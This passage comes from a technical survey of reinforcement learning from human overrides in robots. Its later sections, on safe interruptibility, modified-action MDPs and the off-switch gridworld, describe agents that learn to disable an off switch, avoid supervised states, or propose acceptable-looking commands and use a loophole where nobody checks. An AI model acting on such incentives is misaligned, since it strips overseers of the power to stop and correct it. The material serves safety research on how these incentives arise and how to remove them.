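Like HACO, it needs no reward from the environment. The ordinary critic loss, with the reward set to zero, propagates the labels back to steps that have none. With a discount factor of 0.9, a step leading into the lorry state has a target of −0.9 while the policy would keep straight there, and +0.9 once the policy has learned to turn left. The critic can therefore distinguish a dangerous approach from a harmless one without a designer having to specify a penalty for crashing.

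*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) applies this approach to real robots, which learned from scratch with raw camera input in as little as 15 minutes, using only interventions and demonstrations. This shows that a critic can learn useful values from overrides alone, but not how much of the benefit came from the labels on rejected proposals.

Both methods need a log of both the proposed and the executed action, so neither could use the records of Hug-DRL or the drone system unchanged. They also need the value term on overridden records, because the ranking reaches the policy only through the critic and applies in exactly the states where the person took over. Masking the value term there would prevent the policy from learning much of what the person had taught the critic.

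A ranking corrects the critic only near the proposal that the person rejected. If the estimate for holding straight falls but the estimate for steering 5 degrees right is still too high, the policy may choose that next, and the person will have to reject it too. The labels are also the person's opinions, not measured returns. A person who overrides a good action gives it the same −1 as an action that would have caused a crash.

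### Storing overrides twice

HIL-SERL (Luo and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2025), the robot-training system that several earlier comparisons used as their baseline, gives the critic more of the person's data instead. It uses two replay buffers, one for everything that happens during training and one for demonstrations recorded beforehand. Human corrections go into both, and each training batch draws half of its records from each buffer.

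Suppose the first buffer contains 10,000 records, including 1,000 corrections recorded while a person was in control, and the second contains those 1,000 corrections and another 1,000 records from demonstrations. If a batch of 64 takes 32 records from each buffer, an autonomous record has a 32 in 10,000 chance of being drawn. A correction has the same chance plus another 32 in 2,000, so training uses it six times as often, which helps offset how few corrections there are.

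HIL-SERL doesn't appear to mask its policy loss. It uses a standard off-policy objective, in which the critic evaluates the policy's own action in every sampled state, whether or not the override flag is set. It has no separate imitation loss either, so the person's actions influence the policy only through the critic, as in HI-RL. If people controlled 30 per cent of the steps in the first buffer, a mask would remove the value term from roughly two thirds of every batch, because human actions would make up about 10 of the 32 records from that buffer and all 32 from the second.

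*Res-HIL* uses the same two buffers with TD3 and adds an imitation loss. It starts from a robot policy that learned from 20 demonstrations and then stays fixed. A second, residual policy learns a correction, and the robot carries out the sum of the two outputs. When a person takes over, their command replaces the whole sum. The residual policy's target is the person's action minus the fixed policy's. If the fixed policy would move the gripper 2 millimetres and the person moves it 5, the target is 3.

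The residual policy's loss has three parts. The critic's estimate for the combined action applies to every record, overridden or not, without a mask. A small penalty keeps the corrections modest, and an imitation loss with a fixed weight of 0.4 applies to records of human control. The reward also includes penalties of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018 on the last three autonomous steps before a takeover, counting back from the takeover. These penalties fall on actions the policy carried out, so the critic doesn't learn to attribute them to the person's correction.

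The researchers tested the system on five tasks with a real robot arm. They ran each training session three times and evaluated every policy from 50 starting positions.

| Task | HIL-SERL, 10 minutes | Res-HIL, 10 minutes | HIL-SERL, final | Res-HIL, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg in hole, easy | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Peg in hole, hard | 30% | 64% | 94% | 96% |
| Inserting a vent lid | 10% | 50% | 84% | 100% |
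| Routing a cable, two cameras | 0% | 66% | 0% | 88% |
| Routing a cable, three cameras | 0% | 92% | 0% | 100% |

On the cable tasks, the fixed policy succeeded in 46 and 70 per cent of attempts before any online training, so Res-HIL had much less to learn than HIL-SERL. On the vent task, HIL-SERL would have reached 100 per cent if the researchers had counted it as a success when the robot pushed the lid through the opening without inserting its edges in the right order.

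Removing one part of the method at a time on the easy peg task showed that the imitation loss mattered most. Without it, the agent reached 20 per cent success within 30 minutes, while the full method reached 100 per cent in 8 minutes. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, in which a policy that learned from people only through the critic lost most of its improvement. Without the penalty before takeovers, the agent reached 92 per cent success but still needed frequent help.

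HIL-SERL, however, reached 100 per cent on the same peg task without an imitation loss, using the same robot and the same kind of interventions, so off-policy learning from overrides doesn't always need one. An imitation loss may matter more for a residual policy, which starts with no correction and has to find one from the gradient of a critic that is still learning. *Res-HIL* doesn't test a version with a mask, so its results don't show whether the value term on overridden records helped or did harm.

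### Raising only actions that reached the robot

The policy can also learn from the critic without following its slope at an untried action. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ALOE*, train a large vision-language-action model, a network with about 3 billion parameters that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Their policy loss is a weighted form of imitation. It makes the actions in the replay buffer more probable, with more weight on those the critic rates above the policy's average:

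$$w = \exp\Bigl(\operatorname{clip}\bigl(A/\beta,\,-\epsilon,\,\epsilon\bigr)\Bigr), \qquad A = Q(s_t, a_t^{\text{exec}}) - V(s_t)$$

$V(s_t)$ is the critic's average estimate for several actions drawn from the current policy. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the weight responds to the advantage, and the clip function limits the result to between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ so that no single record dominates. (The model can't compute exact probabilities for its movements, so the software applies the weight to the error of a related prediction task instead.)

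In the lorry example, suppose the policy always holds straight, $\beta$ is 1 and $\epsilon$ is 2. With the critic's mistaken estimate of 12, the person's left turn has an advantage of −2 and a weight of 0.14. With the correct estimate of −18.4, the advantage would be 28.4, which the limit reduces to 2, for a weight of 7.4. The policy still learns the left turn despite the critic's error, but about 55 times more slowly. Nothing in the loss makes holding straight more probable in this state, because no record contains that action. Hug-DRL's unmasked value term would pull the policy towards holding straight.

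ALOE uses no override flag in this loss. The same formula applies to the person's actions and the policy's own, and the critic's output determines how much each one counts. However, the policy can learn only from actions that have been carried out, whereas TD3 can move the policy towards an action between two recorded ones if the critic's slope points there.

Two further precautions deal with the critic's guesses. The first is pessimism, which ALOE applies by training several critics and using the lowest of their estimates when it updates the policy. Two critics with data on the left turn should both estimate about 10. For holding straight, where neither has data, one might estimate 12 and the other −5, and using the lower figure restores a high weight for the person's turn. This works only if the critics' guesses differ. ALOE's critics share most of one network and are separate only in their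 final parts, so their errors may well be similar. On objects that the robot hadn't seen in training, taking the lowest estimate still gave a higher success rate than taking the average, and four critics did better than two.

As a second precaution, the operator stops the robot when it is about to drop or damage a phone, and the software ends that stretch of the recording and labels it a failure. The operator then completes the task by remote control, and the software stores this as separate data. The last autonomous action before the takeover therefore counts as part of a failure. In the lorry example, the critic would learn that the approach had ended badly, much as it would from a crash, and its target would no longer include the untested estimate of 12.

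Yang and colleagues also compare the two kinds of target for training a critic on mixed data. One uses the next action in the recording, which may be the person's. For the step before the lorry, this target would be $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$, a value the car can reach only with the person's help. The other uses an action from the current policy, as TD3 does. They choose the second, and they evaluate 50 movements at a time, or about 1.7 seconds of motion, so that a reward at the end of a long task passes through far fewer estimates to reach the beginning.

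ALOE had the highest final success rate on all four tasks tested: packing a phone, folding laundry, sorting products and assembling a phone, with 60 attempts per task. On laundry, it succeeded in 58.7 per cent of attempts. When the researchers hid the actions from the critic, so that it could judge only states, success fell to 50.3 per cent. When they also replaced the current-policy target with the returns recorded in the mixed data, it fell to 45.0 per cent. The results are in the order expected from the argument about critics, but each figure has an uncertainty of about 6 percentage points, so either drop alone could be due to chance.

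## What the policy learns from the person's action

A mask stops training from crediting the policy with the person's action, but it gives the policy nothing else to learn from at that step. People take over where the policy does badly, so a mask used alone removes the policy's training in the states where it most needs to improve.

The critic makes up for a little of this because it still learns from overridden steps. If each override reduces the agent's reward, the policy learns to avoid states that lead to one. But if the policy reaches such a state anyway, its behaviour there is largely untrained. Wang and colleagues expected this weakness in their drone, so they added a second term to the loss.

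### Adding an imitation loss

The combined loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t (1 - g_t)\,A_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \;+\; \alpha \sum_t g_t\,\lVert \mu_\theta(s_t) - a_t^{h}\rVert^2$$

The first sum is the masked policy loss. The second is an imitation loss that applies only to overridden steps, so each step contributes to only one of the two sums. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the imitation and was 2.0 for the drone.

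The imitation loss has the same form as part of the ordinary policy loss. The drone's policy draws each command from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, so the policy loss on an action $a$ contains the term $A\,(a - \mu)^2 / 2\sigma^2$. Imitation therefore moves the mean command as the policy loss would if the person's action had a fixed advantage of $2\alpha\sigma^2$. The variance starts at 1.8, so this advantage is 7.2 at the beginning of training.

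The advantage in the imitation loss can't turn negative, unlike the advantage in an unmasked loss, so this imitation loss always pulls the policy towards what the person did.

### The drone experiments

Wang and colleagues compared five ways of training the drone in simulation. It had to cross a field ten metres square, scattered with walls and buckets, without hitting anything. They generated 100 random layouts and used 90 for training and 10 for testing. Each method trained on up to a million frames. A route planner with a complete map served as the expert, and a model of human operators determined when the planner took over. In the main test, the drone flew without the expert.

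| Training method | Source of the training signal | Collisions when flying alone |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded flights | expert's actions on its own routes | 40% |
| DAgger | expert's actions in states the policy reached | 24% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (PPO) | rewards, including real collisions | 22.5% |
| Mask alone | rewards on autonomous steps | 42% |
| Mask and imitation loss | rewards, plus expert's actions on overridden steps | 0% |

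The figures are averages over the last five evaluations, so 0 per cent means no collisions in about 50 flights through the same ten layouts. The true rate could be a few per cent, but the gap to 42 per cent is far too large to be due to chance in the test flights.

Because the policy trained with the mask alone did acceptably under supervision, a supervised test would have missed the problem.

The last two rows differ only in the imitation loss, so the experiment is good evidence for adding one. It doesn't measure the benefit of the mask, since both versions had one. Imitation probably doesn't fully explain the 0 per cent crash rate, because the DAgger policy imitated the expert in every state it reached and still crashed in 24 per cent of tests. The policy with both terms kept further from obstacles than the DAgger and PPO policies did, which is what a penalty for overrides would encourage.

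Wang and colleagues then trained a real drone, 38 centimetres across, to fly between pillars made of foam board. They started from the simulation policy and adjusted it with 100,000 frames of expert flying. A human operator watched each flight and took over by remote control when necessary. The operator's share of control fell substantially during training, but not as low as in simulation, where it dropped below 1 per cent. Wang and colleagues blame noisy depth images and a delay of up to 0.4 seconds between observation and command.

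For safety reasons, an operator supervised every test of the real drone. The policy trained with only the mask had also done acceptably in supervised tests, so the falling intervention rate doesn't show that the real drone could have flown without an operator.

### Giving overrides more weight

The drone's loss gives every overridden step the same weight $\alpha$. Methods that train by imitation without any reward have used other weightings. They have no policy loss to mask, but they require a choice about whether the policy should imitate its own recorded actions as well as the person's.

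HG-DAgger discards the robot's actions and trains only on the human ones. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues argue in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) that this can change the policy too much. After training, the robot may behave differently even where it used to do well, and so reach states for which there are no corrections. Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), also trains on the robot's actions to keep the policy close to its previous behaviour, but draws half of each training batch from overrides. If the data contain 9,000 robot steps and 1,000 overridden ones, training uses each overridden step nine times as often as each robot step.

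Mandlekar and colleagues tested IWR on two simulated tasks with narrow margins for error, threading a rod through a ring and loading a coffee machine. Operators watched the robot in a web browser and took over by moving a smartphone. Each started with 30 demonstrations and then added three rounds of corrections. Together, the three rounds contained about as many human-controlled steps as the demonstrations.

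| Method | Threading, one operator | Coffee machine, three operators |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Additional full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| IWR without extra weight on overrides | 74.7% | not tested |
| IWR | 87.3% | 87.5% |

A better policy also collects better data in the next round, which could explain part of the gap. To check, the researchers trained IWR on the data that HG-DAgger had collected. The resulting policy succeeded in 87.3 per cent of threading attempts and 85.6 per cent of coffee attempts, nearly the same as with IWR's own data. So most of the gain came from how IWR used the corrections. The extra weight on overrides had a less consistent effect. On the threading data that IWR had collected, training without the extra weight still gave a success rate of 86.0 per cent.

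### Leaving out the steps before an override

IWR imitates everything the robot did on its own, including the mistake that made the person step in. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, a system that divides the data into demonstrations, overrides, ordinary robot steps and the 15 robot steps before each override, and drops the last group. Fifteen steps take about two seconds, which was the operator's average reaction time.

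Sirius then sets each group's share of training. Overrides get 50 per cent, the steps before them get nothing, demonstrations keep their original share, and ordinary robot steps fill the rest. The weight of a step is the share set for its group divided by the group's actual share of the data. Suppose the data are 10 per cent demonstrations, 10 per cent overrides, 5 per cent steps before overrides and 75 per cent ordinary robot steps. An overridden step then has a weight of $0.5 / 0.1 = 5$, a demonstration step a weight of 1, and an ordinary robot step a weight of $0.4 / 0.75$, or about 0.53.

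Leaving out bad actions is the safest rule for imitation, which can only make a recorded action more probable. Copying this rule into the mask of a policy loss would be a mistake. A policy loss can make a bad action less probable, but only if it includes that action and its poor result.

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated and two real tasks, including inserting gears and packing coffee pods. They report higher success rates than those of earlier methods, by 8 per cent in simulation and 27 per cent on the real robot. In simulation, removing the special weight of any one group lowered performance, and a 50 per cent share for overrides worked better than a larger or smaller one. The real-robot results come from one training run per method with 32 test attempts each, and a single operator supervised each task.

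Liu and colleagues also tried to learn the weights from a critic, which did poorly. They suggest that a critic struggles to learn values from data like theirs, in which every recording ended in success because the operator had rescued every failing attempt.

A fixed two-second window can't suit every supervisor. When *ROVE* trained a humanoid robot to put bread in a toaster, operators usually let it make three to five failed attempts before taking over. Sirius would have dropped the end of the last attempt and trained the robot to imitate the earlier ones.

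### Learning from the decision not to step in

If a person is watching and does nothing, the robot's behaviour was probably good enough. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, use this evidence by modelling the decision to intervene. In their model, people compare the action they would take with what they expect the robot to do, and step in if their own is better by enough to be worth the effort:

$$P(\text{override} \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\Bigl[\Phi\bigl(\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat{\pi}}[\log \pi_\theta(a' \mid s)] - c\bigr)\Bigr]$$

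The policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, is also the model of what the person would do, and the log-probability it gives an action measures how good the person thinks that action is. A second network, $\hat{\pi}$, models what the person expects the robot to do. The constant $c$ is the effort of intervening, and the cumulative normal distribution, $\Phi$, turns the result into a probability.

Suppose the road is clear and $c$ is 1. The policy would turn left with probability 0.9 and hold straight with probability 0.1, and the person expects the car to hold straight. The formula gives an 81 per cent chance of an override. If the car holds straight and the person does nothing, the prediction was poor, and training adjusts the networks to improve it. It can do this by making holding straight more probable. If the two actions were equally probable, the predicted chance of an override would fall to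 16 per cent. The policy can therefore learn from a step on which the person did not intervene.

Training could also improve the prediction by changing $\hat{\pi}$, as though the person had expected a left turn all along. To make this less likely, Korkmaz and Bıyık first train $\hat{\pi}$ on examples of the robot's behaviour. The full loss gives equal weight to predicting when people intervene and to imitating what they then do.

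In four simulated tasks, MILE did at least as well as HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius. However, the simulated supervisors used MILE's own formula to decide when to intervene, which gave it an advantage. A more convincing test used a real person and a robot arm, which had to push an eight-sided block through a matching hole. The person supervised three attempts per round. After four rounds, MILE succeeded 80 per cent of the time, while the other imitation methods hardly improved.

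In a separate study with ten participants, the model predicted interventions better than a plain neural network. But it uses only the current state, whereas *Q-OIL* found that people respond to a lack of recent progress. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may wait to see whether the robot recovers. They also had to set $c$ separately for each task, with values ranging from 3 to 150.

### Loosening imitation where people are inconsistent

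All these weights assume that the person's action is worth copying, but *Q-OIL* found that it is often no better than the robot's. A fixed imitation loss pulls the policy towards good and bad corrections equally, even after the policy has become better than the person. Hug-DRL addresses this by having the critic compare the person's action with the robot's. Another approach is to measure how consistent people are.

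Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, noticed that operators' actions varied little when they picked up a decorative knot but a great deal when they tried to hang it on a small hook. Their system, SiLRI, trains a network on the human data to predict the average human action $\beta(s)$ in each state and its standard deviation $\sigma_\beta(s)$. The policy loss for a state is

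$$\frac{-Q\bigl(s, \mu_\theta(s)\bigr) + \lambda(s)\,\lVert \mu_\theta(s) - \beta(s)\rVert^2}{1 + \lambda(s)}$$

When $\lambda(s)$ is 0, the policy follows only the critic. When it is 4, imitation accounts for four fifths of the total weight. Another network learns $\lambda(s)$, which rises while the squared distance between the policy's action and the average human action exceeds $6\,\sigma_\beta(s) + 0.1$, and falls otherwise. Here $\sigma_\beta(s)$ is the standard deviation of the human actions. If the squared distance is 0.3 and people are consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the limit is 0.22 and imitation becomes stronger. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the limit is 0.7 and imitation becomes weaker.

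SiLRI applies both terms of the policy loss in every state, without a mask, because its network can predict a human action even where nobody took over. This network learns from the demonstrations and from the steps flagged as overrides. The flagged steps also count more in training the critic, the policy and the network for $\lambda(s)$, because SiLRI, like HIL-SERL, draws half of every batch from a buffer of human data.

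The researchers trained SiLRI on eight tasks with two real robot arms. They compared it with HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and ConRFT, which combines a critic with a fixed imitation weight. The table gives the results for the four tasks in their robustness test, with 15 attempts per task and condition. In the disturbed condition, someone moved the object while the robot was reaching for it or pushing it.

| Method | Hanging the knot | Average of four tasks | Average when disturbed |
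|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 53% | 72% | 22% |
| HIL-SERL | 0% | 42% | 20% |
| ConRFT | 0% | 58% | 33% |
| SiLRI | 100% | 88% | 68% |

HG-DAgger often led early in training, but on the knot task its success rate later fell to 40 per cent as the operator added more clumsy corrections. A variant of SiLRI with a constant imitation weight also started fast and later declined when closing a bin lid. Without any imitation, the robot learned this task about as well but took roughly 13 minutes longer. Imitation mainly saved time here, whereas the drone kept crashing without it. One likely reason is that SiLRI's policy still learns from the critic in the states where people take over, while the drone's mask prevented this.

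The researchers also compared a skilled and an unskilled operator on a task of pushing a T-shaped block. SiLRI's success rate stayed around 74 per cent towards the end of training. HG-DAgger's averaged 63 per cent but varied much more between the two operators. The comparison included only one operator of each kind, so it is weak evidence about skill in general.

### A separate limit for each joint

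People can be consistent in one part of a movement and inconsistent in another. For example, an operator plugging in a charger may always correct the height the same way but turn the wrist differently each time. SiLRI sets a single limit for the whole action, while BEE sets one for each joint or direction of movement.

BEE's policy refines the suggestions of a fixed robot model. Zhao and colleagues train a correction model to predict how a person would change each suggestion. It gives an expected corrected action $\hat{a}_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each of the $D$ components of the action. Training then tries to keep the policy's average deviation below a fixed limit:

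$$\rho = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{(a_i - \hat{a}_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

On the charging task, the spread of human corrections was about three times as large for the least consistent joint as for the most consistent one. Because the formula squares the spread, the same deviation counts about nine times as much on the most consistent joint. The policy therefore stays close to the person's corrections on that joint and has more freedom to follow the critic on the others.

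| Task | Starting policy | RL Token | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0% | 58.3% | 100.0% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0.0% | 21.7% | 85.0% |
| Aligning a cloth | 36.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 76.7% | 90.0% |

Each figure comes from 60 attempts. BEE also needed less human control than RL Token on the three real tasks. When hanging the snack packet, for example, a person controlled 17 per cent of steps with BEE, compared with 62 per cent with RL Token. RL Token reached 96.7 per cent on the charging task, but with about three times as much data.

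Plain imitation of the operator's corrections made the policy worse on the charging task. DAgger started from the same policy, and its success rate fell from 90 per cent to 63.3 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues also report a success rate of zero for SiLRI and HIL-SERL on the snack and bowl tasks. This is weak evidence about SiLRI's way of limiting imitation, because both systems had to learn a policy from scratch, while BEE started from a trained robot model. A fairer comparison is with a version of BEE that uses a single limit for each state instead of separate limits but is otherwise unchanged. That version matched BEE on the charging task but did much worse on the snack task, as did imitating the raw corrections directly.

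SiLRI and BEE both use consistency as a proxy for quality, so if an operator makes the same mistake every time, both methods treat the mistake as reliable and hold the policy close to it. The estimates also need enough corrections, and Zhao and colleagues note that BEE's are less reliable where there are few corrections.

### Filtering by what the action achieved

The hesitation that *ROVE* observed after takeovers is a mistake of this kind. *ROVE* therefore judges each block of 16 actions by its result. Its critic estimates the value of a state, and a block's advantage is the reward during the block plus the change in value from start to end. The reward for most steps is −1. If the value rises from −200 to −150 during a block, the advantage is $50 - 16 = 34$. If the operator hesitates and the value stays at −200, the advantage is −16.

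The data contain many poor attempts, so a critic that averaged over them would underestimate what a good recovery can achieve. *ROVE* trains its critic to be optimistic by giving outcomes above its estimate a weight of 0.7 and outcomes below it a weight of 0.3. If half the attempts from a state return −100 and half return −300, an ordinary critic would estimate −200, while ROVE's would estimate −160.

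The software then labels the 30 per cent of blocks with the highest advantages as good and the rest as bad, whether a person or the robot was in control. The policy trains on all of them, with the label as an extra input. When the robot acts, the software computes the movement under each label and shifts the result away from the bad version and towards the good one, so poor corrections are still useful as examples of what to avoid.

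Over three rounds of data collection, the robot's success rate rose from 45 to 80 per cent at erasing a whiteboard (20 test attempts) and from 56.7 to 86.7 per cent at putting bread in a toaster (30 attempts). Each round also added new data, so the filter doesn't account for the whole improvement. *ROVE* had a higher average success rate across the two tasks than HG-DAgger and RECAP. RECAP is a similar method that labels everything the operator does after the initial hesitation as good, but it also trains its critic differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

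The filter's accuracy depends on its critic. To improve the critic, the team added 180 videos per task to its training data, showing people doing the job by hand and failing in half of them. On one test recording, a critic trained without these videos overestimated the value of a partly erased whiteboard. Such an error can make the software label a careless wipe as good and train the robot to repeat it.

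## What the mask leaves: the incentive to avoid or invite overrides

The mask and the imitation loss both apply to steps that the person controls. On the steps before a takeover the agent is still in control, so the flag is 0 and the policy loss works at full strength. The advantage on those steps depends on everything that follows, including the rewards that arrive while the person is driving:

$$A_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots - V(s_t)$$

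The agent can learn to steer towards takeovers that raise its return and away from those that lower it. Some researchers use this incentive deliberately, adding penalties so that the agent needs less help. Others look for learning rules that leave the agent indifferent to overrides.

### The step before the takeover

Suppose the car is one step short of the lorry. If it brakes, it earns nothing on this step but then passes the lorry unaided, for a return of $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. If it keeps its speed, it earns 1 point, and its policy would then hold straight and crash. But the person turns left in time, so the recorded return is $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$. The mask removes the person's turn from the policy loss but leaves in the earlier decision to keep speed, which gets credit for the full 10 points, so the policy learns not to brake. For a car driving alone, the same decision is worth about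 −15.6.

Li and colleagues' simulated car headed for the edge of the road when takeovers carried no penalty, and it probably learned to do so in a similar way.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes the opposite case. A warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors for 0.6 points or carry boxes in from outside for 1 point. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside in the rain, someone shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. A trip is therefore worth 0.5 points on average, ignoring the time it takes to get outside. The robot learns to stay indoors, even though nobody penalised the shutdowns and the rain has nothing to do with how well it works.

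When the gate depends only on the state, the mask gives the exact gradient of the reward that the agent earns with its supervisor present. Not braking and staying indoors earn more of that reward, so neither result comes from an error in the mask.

### Learning as if nobody will step in again

Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn the task as though the shutdowns will never happen again. They call this property safe interruptibility. They first treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, not as an event in its environment:

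$$\pi_{\text{int}}(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi_h(a \mid s) + \bigl(1 - \theta_t I(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

The policy $\pi_{\text{int}}$ is the mixed policy again, with $\theta_t I(s)$ as the gate. $I(s)$ indicates whether someone has asked for an interruption, and $\theta_t$ is the probability that the system obeys. The policy $\pi$ is safely interruptible if, after learning from data that $\pi_{\text{int}}$ produced, its performance without interruptions eventually matches that of the best possible policy. This must hold for any pattern of interruptions and any replacement behaviour, with $\theta_t$ rising towards 1.

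A small example shows why maximising reward during training isn't enough. In one state, an agent can earn 0.9 and stay there, or earn 1 and move to a second state. In the second state it can earn 1 again, but a supervisor often forces an action that earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.5 and no interruptions, always taking the 1-point action is worth 2 and staying put is worth 1.8. If the supervisor steps in at least half the time, always trying to take the 1-point action is worth at most 1.75. The agent that earns the most during training therefore stays put, and it continues to do so after the supervisor has left.

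Whether an algorithm learns this lesson depends on how it estimates the value of the next state. Q-learning, a classic off-policy algorithm, moves its estimate $Q(s_t, a_t^{\text{exec}})$ towards

$$r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')$$

The second term uses the best next action by the agent's own estimates, whatever the supervisor did next. Sarsa, a similar on-policy algorithm, uses the next action in the recording:

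$$r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}^{\text{exec}})$$

Sarsa's target uses the next action actually taken, so if the supervisor chose that action, a poor result lowers the value of the step before. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa isn't. Their modified version, "Safe Sarsa", draws the next action in its target from the agent's own policy, even if the supervisor was in control. TD3's target in Wu and colleagues' driving simulator also takes the next action from the agent's policy.

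They leave open whether policy-search methods, which include policy gradients, can be made safe as easily. Their example suggests that a mask alone wouldn't make them safe, because the masked gradient leads towards the policy that earns the most reward with the supervisor present. In the example, that policy is to stay put.

### Two ways to escape an override

Langlois and Everitt generalise this setting as a modified-action Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process specifies the states, the actions, the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. Their version adds a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that the environment receives action $a$ when the agent has policy $\pi$ in state $s$. This function can describe the person with a steering wheel or a program that blocks certain commands. Because it depends on the whole policy, it can also describe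 a supervisor who inspects how the agent would behave in other states.

In this model, an algorithm can respond to overrides in two ways. It may favour policies that steer towards states with fewer overrides, for example by moving out of the supervisor's sight or disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call this an adversarial state incentive. The warehouse robot that stays indoors is a harmless example. The algorithm may also favour policies whose current action is not modified, which they call an adversarial policy incentive. If a person approves each command on a screen, the policy could learn to propose commands that look acceptable. Their evolution strategy showed this incentive when it behaved well in simulation and used the loophole in reality.

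The same toy problem also separates the two incentives. Empirical Sarsa, the version that uses the recorded next action, chose to do the task in simulation, where nobody checks, and used the loophole there. That earned 1 point, while doing the real task honestly would have earned 2. It avoided the state with the supervisor but did nothing to deceive the supervisor. Virtual Sarsa, which draws the next action from the agent's own policy as Safe Sarsa does, behaved like Q-learning. It kept trying to use the loophole in reality, and the supervisor kept stopping it.

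Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable here, despite their low scores, because the supervisor can see from their open attempts that the reward has a loophole.

### The off-switch experiments

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of the state incentive. An agent moves through a grid towards a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. On the way it enters a narrow corridor, where there is a 50 per cent chance that it will be stopped until the episode ends after 100 steps. The agent can take a longer route and first step on a button that disables the stopping mechanism. Pressing the button gives a higher average score, but the designers want an agent that ignores it.

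A2C, a policy-gradient method with a critic, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, an extension of Q-learning that uses neural networks, did not. Rainbow's software needed one correction. While the mechanism holds the agent in place, the agent may propose "left" but the executed action is "up", so the program had to credit "up". If it had credited "left", the interruption would have looked like a property of the corridor, as if moving left there sometimes failed.

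The A2C agent had no mask, and a mask probably wouldn't have changed its behaviour. The agent walks to the button before anyone has stopped it, so all of those steps have a flag of 0.

Langlois and Everitt repeated the test with their four algorithms. They also used a second world by Leike and colleagues, in which a flask of whisky lies on the way to the goal. Drinking it earns the agent a few points but makes most of its later moves random. The agent should avoid the flask, because the modified actions come from lasting damage rather than a supervisor's choice.

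| Algorithm | Action used to value the next state | Presses the button | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | best action by its own estimates | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | drawn from its own policy | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | executed action | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy | none, compares total rewards | yes | no |

Langlois and Everitt report that all final policies from the same algorithm agreed. They give the number of training runs per algorithm as 15 in the main text but 10 in the appendix. During training in the off-switch world, individual runs of Virtual Sarsa switched between strategies, which they attribute to a fixed learning rate. Because the worlds are tiny, the table is better read as a demonstration of the theory than as a measure of how often a robot would disable its switch.

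No algorithm did what the designers wanted in both worlds. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions ignores both a supervisor's overrides and the random movement caused by drinking whisky. The designer can get the intended behavior in both worlds by choosing what to log. If the log for the whisky world contains the proposed action, Q-learning treats the random movement as part of how the world responds to that action and learns to avoid the flask.

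### Why on-policy and off-policy are the wrong categories

Whether the agent learns to press the button depends on whether the target contains the action that the agent would have taken or the action that someone else took. Leike and colleagues instead explained their results by the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning, but this doesn't account for Virtual Sarsa. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, because it values the next state using an action from its current policy, yet it leaves the button alone. Empirical Sarsa is also on-policy, and it presses the button.

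The reverse can also happen, because an off-policy algorithm can let overrides back into its targets. Many such algorithms speed up learning by adding several recorded rewards before using the critic's estimate:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \gamma^3 \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+3}, a')$$

With three-step targets, if the person takes over at step $t+1$, the second and third rewards come from the person's driving. Leike and colleagues turned off multi-step targets in Rainbow for this kind of reason. With three-step targets, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky, which means that the actions changed by the whisky had begun to affect its estimates. A designer who relies on an off-policy algorithm to ignore overrides should therefore check how many steps its targets span.

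Langlois and Everitt's definitions suggest that a masked policy gradient with recorded returns behaves much like Empirical Sarsa, though they don't analyse this case. The mask removes the loss on an overridden step, so training doesn't adjust the policy's choice on that step to the override. The returns for earlier steps still include the rewards recorded under the person's control, just as Empirical Sarsa's target includes the person's action. The policy therefore has a state incentive but no policy incentive.

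The comparison is closest when the gate depends only on the state. The agent's proposal then can't change the probability of an override on the current step, so a policy incentive to avoid or invite one would have no effect. In that case, a solution to Empirical Sarsa's equations is also a policy that earns the most reward under supervision, which is the masked gradient's objective. The comparison is less close if the person vetoes individual proposals, because the masked update also depends on the critic's estimate.

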